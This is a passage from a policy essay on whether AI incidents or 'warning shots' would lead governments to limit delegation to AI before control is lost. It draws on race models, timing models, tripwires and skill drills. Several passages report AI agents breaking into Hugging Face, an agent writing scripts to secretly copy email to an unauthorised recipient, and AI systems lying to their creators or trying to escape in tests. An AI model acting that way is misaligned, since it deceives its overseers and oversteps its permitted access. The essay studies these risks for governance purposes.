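The cases support a weaker version of this claim. Knight Capital's failure in 2012 contributed to a new American regulation, and evidence gathered after 1987 led to a stricter ozone treaty. Later shocks and discoveries mattered, but they extended an approach governments had already chosen. This was fortunate for ozone, because the original treaty limited the chemicals causing the damage. In share trading, every later scare led to better safeguards for automated trading but did not reduce it. A government's first response to an AI shock may therefore deserve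 more care than its immediate importance would justify.

Leicht advises building broad alliances now. Trade unions, for instance, would lead the debate after a wave of job losses, and they may have no reason to listen to AI safety researchers who had ignored them until then.

### Limits on attention and money

Even a well-understood shock has to get the public's attention, and *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) suggests that this may be getting harder. The study used Google searches to measure public interest in 18 hurricanes over a year each, six from before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. It reports that interest fell significantly both during and after the pandemic. It attributes this to a flood of information and misinformation, together with political polarisation, which has made people harder to reach.

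This evidence is suggestive at best for AI. Six storms per period is a small sample, and searches measure public curiosity rather than government action. People have also lived with hurricanes all their lives, whereas an AI system attacking a hospital would be new to them. The numbing would be more worrying if AI incidents became as regular as hurricanes.

International leaders also have limited attention. Petya Alexandrova studied more than two decades of meetings of the European Council, where EU heads of government set priorities, to see which outside crises reached its agenda. Man-made incidents were more likely to reach it than natural disasters, and events were more likely to reach it if they killed more people or happened nearby. Being man-made would help an AI disaster get onto the agenda, but most of the automated failures in the table killed few people or none.

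A disaster can also use up the resources needed to prevent the next one. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet model this for climate change in *Defocusing Disasters?* (2026). In their model, a flood makes voters more worried about future floods, so they want more action on emissions. But it also destroys output and creates rebuilding work, which leaves less money, administrative effort and political attention for anything else. Whether the flood leads to more action on emissions depends on which effect is larger.

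*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies a similar idea to gradual disempowerment. The process begins with what Sahoo calls salience capture, in which AI systems choose which news people see and favour whatever provokes the strongest reaction, so that visible problems crowd out more important ones. Governments move money and specialists from prevention to the latest crisis, and they delegate more to AI because human deliberation seems slow. Eventually they have too few experts left to question the AI's recommendations, and rebuilding that expertise costs more than any institution will pay. If Sahoo is right, frequent shocks would speed up the loss of control that they were supposed to reveal.

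His model tracks "capacity", meaning an institution's ability to challenge and change what AI recommends. An institution that delegates everything loses 8% of its capacity a year, and one that doesn't use its capacity loses another 9%. An institution with both losses would have about 16% of its capacity left after ten years. In his simulations, institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Under other assumptions, this takes from 8 to 50 years.

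These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. The published equation includes no way for capacity to grow, so Sahoo assumes the decline rather than finding it. His real-world check is also doubtful. He calculates that American spending on prevention fell by 39% between 2007 and 2024, but he puts the 2007 amount at $150 billion and says this was about 86% of all federal spending, when the federal government spent trillions that year.

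The mechanism is still plausible. None of Congress's early COVID-19 laws aimed to prevent another pandemic. But the IAEA responded to Chernobyl by raising its safety budget and planning more inspections, so a crisis can also lead to more funding for prevention. Sahoo mainly proposes giving prevention a protected budget that officials could not spend on emergencies. He would also reserve some important decisions for people, even if they decide more slowly, which would directly limit delegation.

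### Why a worse disaster might not slow a race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a frightening accident might not make rivals more careful, as people usually hope it would. He models two rivals, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. In the simplest version of the model, the winner gets everything.

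Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of deploying, and *p* the probability that the AI turns out to be safe. If it isn't safe, a disaster costs each side *D*, whoever caused it. The expected results are:

- deploying first: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − *p*)*D*

A country deciding whether to go first compares these two. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels, and the advantage of going first is *pV* − *I*, which doesn't depend on *D*.

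Suppose winning is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the AI has a 50% chance of being safe. The table shows the effect of doubling the loss from a disaster.

| Cost of a disaster to each side | Expected result of going first | Expected result of waiting | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 40 |
| 400 | −160 | −200 | 40 |

Both options are bad and get worse as the disaster cost rises, but going first stays 40 better. At the lower disaster cost, a country with no rival would deploy only if winning were worth more than 220. In a race, each side deploys once winning is worth more than 20. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the disaster cost raises its upper end to 420, so a greater danger widens the range in which countries deploy at an expected loss.

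The result can be even worse if each side thinks its own safety work is better. Each then believes that waiting would leave development to a more careless rival. A larger possible disaster becomes a reason to hurry, so a warning shot could speed up the race.

The cancellation depends on strong assumptions. A disaster has to be equally likely and equally harmful for a country whether it leads or waits. Above all, the rival has to deploy if the country doesn't, so that waiting never prevents the disaster. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where holding back may keep the peace, so a country has more reason to hold back when war would be more destructive. He also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the rivals choose before the race starts, and cooperation can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

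A real warning shot would probably also change people's estimate of *p*, the chance of safety, which does not cancel out. An accident suggests that the technology is less safe than its developers thought, not only that failures are harmful. If the estimate in the example fell from 50% to 30%, the advantage of going first would drop from 40 to 20, and below 10% it would become negative. Under Tan's own equations, a warning shot could therefore work in more cases than his conclusion suggests. But if winning were worth thousands instead of 100, even a frightening accident might not lower the estimate enough to remove the advantage of going first.

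The model also fits a race between developers better than it fits gradual disempowerment. If a government lets AI run its pension system and the system fails, most of the harm falls on its own citizens. A rival government that kept human staff would largely escape that harm, so it would not cancel out between the two governments. The model is more relevant where delegating to AI brings a competitive advantage and failures affect everyone, as they might with automated weapons.

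Tan thinks the race can be stopped. He would make developers deposit money before deployment and lose it if they released a system without independent safety certification. He would also make the winner share the gains. If the two sides split them equally, going first would cost money and bring no extra gain. A warning shot could lead governments to adopt such rules, so his position is closer to Chatham House's than it first appears.

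### Why famous cases exaggerate the effect of shocks

Most of the cases in the table are included because a shock occurred. Entry-level hiring is the only example of a slow change that never produced one, and there may be many more. The table therefore can't show how often gradual delegation leads to a shock. Nor can it show how often shocks lead to rules, because people remember and study the shocks that did.

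Chatham House's evidence has the same limitation. It covers three crises in detail, chosen partly for their different kinds of response, but no period in which governments made rules without a crisis. Its claim that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone may be true, but the ozone treaty is a partial counterexample because governments had planned to negotiate limits before they learned of the Antarctic losses.

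Studies that include the uneventful cases find much less evidence that disasters lead to reform. Nohrstedt and colleagues note that earlier research mostly studied one or a few cases at a time. In their comparison of 85 countries, those hit worse by disasters tended, if anything, to improve their disaster policies slightly less than the others.

About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement over the period, regardless of the disasters they had experienced. A researcher who looked for reform in one country after a flood would therefore usually have found it, and might well have credited the flood. The same problem applies to any single success story, though the scores themselves are less reliable because governments rated their own progress. Some governments also did much better than others after similar disasters. Chile reported large improvements and Japan hardly any, although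 both had suffered unusually heavily by their own past standards.

Comparing pairs of similar events, as Boydstun and her colleagues did, partly guards against this bias. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are one such pair, but one pair isn't enough to prove that fallout across borders made the difference.

The table may also understate the effects of the recent cases, because binding rules can take years. Governments adopted a treaty on the safety of nuclear plants eight years after Chernobyl, and the EU's trading rules took almost as long after the flash crash. By that standard, it is far too early to conclude that the AI agent break-ins will produce no binding international rule. That conclusion is more reasonable for WannaCry, which happened in 2017.

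### What separates international rules from national fixes

The cases differ most clearly in whether one country could deal with the problem alone. American regulators could halt trading in American shares, and a California law could cover the companies that made the chatbots. But Sweden could not make a Soviet reactor safe or force Moscow to send a warning, and no country could protect the ozone layer by giving up CFCs while others kept using them.

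Needing other countries' help is not enough for joint action if nobody has prepared a way to work with them. WannaCry crossed more borders than Chernobyl's fallout did, but governments had neither an organisation that could call them together nor a draft to discuss, both of which they had after Chernobyl. The US–China incident channel falls somewhere in between, because the two countries could use their regular trade talks but had published no threshold for sending a warning.

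The treaties also left people most of what they valued, including nuclear plants and refrigerators. A treaty that required people to do work that AI could do more cheaply would mean a larger sacrifice, and governments would want proof that their rivals were making it too. That proof may be hard to get. Chatham House says that China cannot accept outside access to the inner workings of its AI models, and that the United States sees no reason to restrain its own companies by treaty.

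By these tests, international rules on delegation are most likely where countries compete directly and have reason to fear each other's mistakes, as in military decisions. They are least likely in public administration, where governments also need them least. The Dutch government restored proportional repayments, and Australia stopped relying only on averaged incomes, without needing other countries' consent. A national rule can limit delegation more directly than most treaties would, provided that keeping it doesn't put the country behind its rivals. That condition holds for a benefits office, which can take an extra week over a decision without losing anything to a foreign competitor, but not for a navy under attack.

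## Would a window open early enough?

A rule that limits delegation is useful only if it takes effect while people can still take back control. People could still do so after the flash crash and the Dutch benefits affair. A gradual loss of control to AI might be different, because the process that produces the shocks could also weaken people's ability to respond.

### When people can no longer recover control

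Writers set different tests for when people can no longer take back the control they have handed to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. Neither dependence on AI nor temporary delegation meets this test by itself.

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo uses a looser test. He asks when people who work on reducing AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This could happen years before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from restricting them. He adds that people's influence over AI risk might fade over several years and may already be fading.

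These tests can give very different dates, because political opposition can change. The online discussion *ai timelines and points of no return* describes a "soft" point of no return, after which governments could in theory switch AI systems off but lack the will to. One participant objects that political will comes and goes, so its absence today doesn't mark a point of no return. This is a good objection, and a shock might restore that will. But will is not enough if people lack the skills and institutions to act on it.

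Suppose a country's tax office employs 10,000 officers, and AI gradually takes over their work. After eight years only 300 officers remain, and the government closes the college that trained them. Two years later, voters want people to make tax decisions again, and parliament agrees. Training enough officers would take most of a decade, and the government can't go that long without taxes. It could still rebuild its staff slowly, perhaps with help from a neighbouring country that had kept its own officers. If all its neighbours had made the same savings, recovery would be much harder. The decisive step may have been closing the college, which was a small budget item at the time.

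In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The tax office would not meet that description, because officials could switch off any of its systems at any time, even though they could not collect taxes afterwards.

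A society could pass the point of no return without noticing because nobody is responsible for how much it delegates to AI overall. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the loss as an accumulation of local decisions, many of them rational. It also says humanity has been resilient because its parts tended to fail in different ways, as with the neighbour that kept its tax officers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect such subtle changes until they have ceded authority.

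Human skill might also drop suddenly while everything seems to work. In the mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a small improvement in AI can cause a sharp fall in human capability once AI passes a critical level, and removing the AI does not simply reverse the fall. The paper presents both effects as predictions for others to test. It also concludes that perfectly reliable AI would leave people the most vulnerable in the long run, presumably because they would never need to practise working without it.

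### Small shocks early, large shocks late

Early shocks may be too small to move governments, while large ones may come when dependence on AI is too deep to reverse. That dependence often makes a shock both larger and harder to respond to. In the hypothetical food supply, the storm did little harm while firms still employed planners, but caused a national emergency once they no longer did. A failure between those two stages might be alarming enough and early enough for governments to act, but nothing guarantees that one will occur, and in some published scenarios no large shock comes before the collapse.

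Leicht argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that even a shock that persuades legislators might come too late for states to gain the capacity to act. He expects the spread of human-level AI to bring job losses, international tension and confusion within governments at about the same time. Officials would then receive so many alarms that they would struggle to tell which mattered.

The dilemma is less severe for shocks that don't depend on how much society has delegated to AI. AI agents broke into Hugging Face while most hospitals and ministries could still work without agents. Unrest over automation could also come early. But people may respond to an early shock with the wrong remedy, such as improving a laboratory's security after a break-in.

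Some early warnings are also too minor for international bodies to act on. On 18 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Engineers can learn a lot from such an incident, but a minister could hardly use it to justify a treaty.

### An illustration with invented numbers

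A simple model shows how the timing works. Call a shock usable if it is strong enough to produce a rule that limits delegation. Suppose that usable shocks arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a year, that the point of no return is *T* years away, and that it takes *L* years to get from a shock to a rule in force. A shock then has to arrive within the first *T* − *L* years. The chance that at least one does is:

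1 − exp(−*r*(*T* − *L*)) if *T* is greater than *L*, and zero otherwise.

Suppose usable shocks occur once every ten years on average, the point of no return is ten years away, and the policy lag is two years. A shock would then have to occur within the next eight years to be early enough, and the expected number in that time is 0.8. The chance of none is exp(−0.8), or 45%, so the chance of at least one is 55%.

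The table gives results for other values. All the inputs are invented, because nobody has measured *r* or *T* for AI. In the last column, the expected number of shocks over ten years is still one, but the rate of shocks grows as exp(0.3*t*), where *t* is the number of years from now. As a result, about four-fifths of the expected shocks fall in the second half of the decade.

| Years to the point of no return | Policy lag in years | Chance with a steady rate | Chance with a growing rate |
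|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 55% | 41% |
| 10 | 6 | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | 2 | 26% | not calculated |

A long lag lowers the odds much more if shocks tend to come late. They probably would, because each failure would affect more people as dependence on AI grew. Even if shocks came at a steady rate, with ten years left, cutting the lag from six years to two would improve the odds exactly as much as doubling the number of usable shocks, without anything else having to go wrong.

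Lags of two and six years are within the range of the earlier cases. But none of those cases produced a binding international limit on delegation, so such a limit could take longer than any of them did.

### What the model leaves out

The formula's most important omission is that people's ability to respond may decline. It treats a shock in year seven as just as useful as one in year one, even if the government has lost half its experts in the meantime. If the share of shocks a government can use falls by 10% a year, the chance of success drops from 55% to 42%, assuming a steady rate of shocks and a two-year lag. The lag could also grow as officials lose the expertise to draft and enforce rules.

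Sahoo expects elections and budgets to continue as before, which could keep this decline hidden. A shock could still lead to hearings and a new law, but officials might then ask the same AI systems how to carry out the law.

The formula also assumes that shocks don't affect each other or the time remaining. An early shock might lead to a narrow fix that makes people less worried about the next one, or start a debate that makes the next one more useful. Tan warns that a shock could also bring the point of no return closer by speeding up a race between rivals. He also cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who found that people facing a greater threat to their survival may do less to reduce it, because the threat makes them more impatient.

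One successful rule might not be enough. A law that kept trained staff in hospitals would not keep them in banks or ministries, so people might need several shocks they could act on, each affecting a different part of society. But a modest early rule could give people more time to pass a stronger one. The formula is best used to compare delays, and its percentages are not forecasts.

### Have people ignored the warnings so far?

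Some AI safety writers now think early failures are fairly likely, mainly because AI's capabilities are so uneven. Early writing on AI safety often assumed there would be no such warning shots, because a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win. But an agent may be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at judging whether anyone will notice it exploiting them. Companies also replace their models often, so a model with unwanted goals may have little reason to wait if it could be replaced before it is strong enough to win. Slower progress would leave more time for such failures.

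In an online discussion from the time of GPT-3, one participant made rough guesses about the chances of AI failures, assuming gradual progress and no solution to the safety problem. He gave a 95% chance of minor failures that mainly damaged trust, 90% for acts comparable to crimes, such as embezzlement, 60% for a major incident, and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world. These estimates are now mostly of historical interest because the attack on Hugging Face was already comparable to a crime. It is more useful now to ask what people do after such failures.

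*Will there be warning shots?* gives a pessimistic answer. The page accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to frontier AI development because of the danger from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to the page, some people in about 2010 expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025, AI systems had done both in tests, and the response had been "a collective shrug". The warnings came in their least worrying form, as rare behaviour in contrived experiments, and a slightly more capable attempt would then seem like old news.

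The page also gives reasons to doubt that a larger disaster would teach the right lesson. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to work out the probable causes and change the design. AI companies can't trace unwanted behaviour to its source in the same way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. COVID-19 is another reason for doubt. Scientists still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, but even that possibility had not led governments to ban the riskiest virus research worldwide.

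The events of 2026 only partly support this view. After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work, and the American and Chinese governments promised an incident channel. But people still disagree about what the July attack showed. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents and that panicked commentators had accepted the industry's story about the power of its products. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* describes the agents' behaviour as troubling but warns that companies' calls to slow down could become "performative restraint".

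Higgins is right that the agents weren't isolated well enough, and the companies do have a reason to make their products sound powerful. But METR's independent investigation found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack. Weak restrictions explain how they could reach Hugging Face but not why so many took part. If informed readers can still disagree about one of the best-documented AI incidents, governments will probably disagree about less clear ones.

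A shock can also increase demand for AI. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Similarly, a ministry whose AI made thousands of wrong decisions might buy a second AI to check the first. Either response could be sensible, but both would mean delegating more to AI.

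Still, even a minor disaster could lead to a drastic response, according to the page. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States toppled the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A prepared group inside government might likewise use a modest AI failure to pass strict limits. So both optimists and pessimists about warning shots have reason to prepare for one, and they disagree mainly about whether to count on it.

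Judging by the record so far, AI incidents will probably be frequent, but few will be usable. Several well-publicised break-ins in one year had not led to any binding limit on delegation by early December 2026, so assuming one usable shock in ten years doesn't seem especially pessimistic.

### How many years are left?

There is no reliable forecast of the point of no return. Kulveit and colleagues quote one of the few direct estimates, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In 2024 he gave a 40% chance that people would gradually cede control to AGI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that led to human extinction. This is one researcher's judgement, but it suggests how soon some people think control could be lost.

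Forecasts of AI capability give looser bounds. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 as the expected date of the first general AI system. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from the institute's demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform very strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

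The table shows the model's results if the point of no return came on some of these dates. The results again assume a steady rate of one usable shock every ten years, counting from the end of 2026.

| Point of no return | Approximate years left | Chance with a two-year lag | Chance with a six-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, the start of Critch's range | 3 | 10% | 0% |
| October 2032, the Metaculus date | 6 | 33% | 0% |
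| 2040, the end of Critch's range | 13 | 67% | 50% |
| 2050, the median expert's date | 23 | 88% | 82% |

The answer therefore depends more on the date than on what governments are likely to do about the lag. Even slow governments would probably get a shock they could use in time if the later dates are right, but only governments that respond quickly would have any chance if the earlier dates are right.

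The point of no return could come before or after AGI arrives, though. Kokotajlo's example suggests that support for limits could disappear while AI was still fairly weak. The point of no return could also come much later than AGI, because a ministry might take many years to reorganise around AI that already works. Leicht expects years to pass between the wide use of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence. People might still have enough influence in that period to change course, but he thinks politics would be unusually volatile.

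Faster progress could also bring a large shock sooner. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports Amodei's September 2026 warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents could be capable of taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If that happened in 2027, most organisations would still have people who remembered how to work without AI. But faster progress also leaves less time, so it isn't obvious how the two effects would balance. A very severe attack might also damage the institutions that had to respond.

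### Shortening the lag

Governments could save time in a crisis by deciding beforehand what officials are allowed to do. In August 2026, The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* described proposed American legislation that would let the Department of Homeland Security throttle or shut down an AI model during a loss-of-control emergency. Hugging Face's chief executive was ambivalent about this power, but he supported mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents. Reporting would save time at the start, when officials may not yet know that anything has happened.

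Officials could most easily use a shutdown power against an experimental model that nobody depended on. If hospitals and pension payments depended on it, they might hesitate until leaving the model on was doing more damage than switching it off would. Those services would need a way to continue without the model for the power to remain usable.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose a more ambitious version, in which governments build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI development and stop it on demand. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Governments could start building the Off Switch before they agreed that a halt was necessary, so after a later shock they would only have to decide to use what they had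 already built.

The proposal is far from ready. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions across their scenarios, including how to use controls on specialised chips and which computers to monitor during a halt. A halt would also address only part of gradual disempowerment, because companies and ministries could go on delegating work to the AI systems they already had. It could delay the point of no return by keeping AI from becoming a better substitute for people.

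Measures that only slow the loss of control can still be worth having. In Sahoo's simulations, measures such as formal ways to challenge AI decisions delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years, though these dates depend on the decline he assumes. He treats the delay as failure because the outcome is the same, but ten extra years could matter a great deal if governments were waiting for a chance to act. With a six-year lag and one usable shock per decade, moving the point of no return from 15 years away to 25 raises the chance of success from 59% to 85%.

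### Making smaller shocks usable

Governments could also agree to act on evidence that would normally seem too undramatic to justify a response. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute, has published a list of possible "tripwires", AI capabilities that would call for a response if they were found in testing. One is the ability to help a non-expert make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A test result could then prompt action as a disaster would, provided that governments had agreed on the response beforehand and kept to it.

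These tripwires concern AI capabilities, but gradual disempowerment also depends on people losing skills. *The enrichment paradox* suggests "fire drills" to maintain human skills in case AI fails. With some additions, these drills could also serve as a tripwire for delegation to AI.

For example, a tax office could switch off its AI for one randomly chosen day a year and publish how much of the normal work its staff completed. Suppose staff completed 80% in the first year, 65% in the third and 45% in the fifth. If the law set a minimum of 50%, the office would then have to hire and train more people before it automated anything else. Officials would get a shock that they could tie to a specific time and place and clearly connect to delegation, while taxpayers would face only a day's delay.

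A failed drill would attract far less attention than a real emergency, so the response to one would have to be automatic. Managers might keep a small group of skilled people just to pass the drills. Some services, such as emergency dispatch, could safely run drills only on past cases. Even so, drills would reveal lost skill much earlier than a system failure would.

Officials could supplement the drills with records kept over many years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that methods like those used in forecasting and long-term studies might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. It also says researchers still lack a formal definition to measure against. But a navy or ministry could start collecting figures before researchers agree on one.

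### The case for acting without a shock

Even in the model's more optimistic ten-year example, there is a 45% chance that no usable shock comes in time. Waiting also does harm, because people keep losing skills in the meantime. If a shock does come, governments will need trained officials, measurements and draft texts to make use of it. Much of the preparation is therefore worth doing whether or not anyone expects a shock.

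Leicht agrees that we need to prepare for superintelligence but doubts that writing specific policies for it now is useful. He argues that too little is known about such systems and that past attempts mostly turned out not to apply. He would work instead on the effects of AI on jobs, on wider access to advanced systems, and on governments' ability to understand the technology. His warning is a good reason to avoid detailed rules for machines that don't exist yet. It applies less to rules on delegating work to AI, because tax offices, banks and navies already exist, and requiring them to keep trained staff doesn't depend on how future AI works.

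Acting early would still have drawbacks. Employers would have to pay people whose work a machine could do, and a rule that kept a better diagnostic system out of hospitals could lead to deaths. This is a reason to prefer measures that preserve people's ability to take over from AI while still letting them use it. If the fear of disempowerment turned out to be wrong, a government could abolish the drills and the staffing requirement in its next budget, whereas replacing a lost generation of tax officers or radiologists would take much longer.

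Conditions are also easier to set before a system comes into use. War on the Rocks urges defence establishments to act before swarms of AI agents enter chains of command, while commanders still know how to work without them and nobody has to give up a system they rely on. A defence ministry could make human-only exercises a condition of buying the agents, and a hospital or tax office could set a similar condition in its next contract. None of them would need to wait for an emergency, because they could set the conditions as part of a purchasing decision they already have to make.
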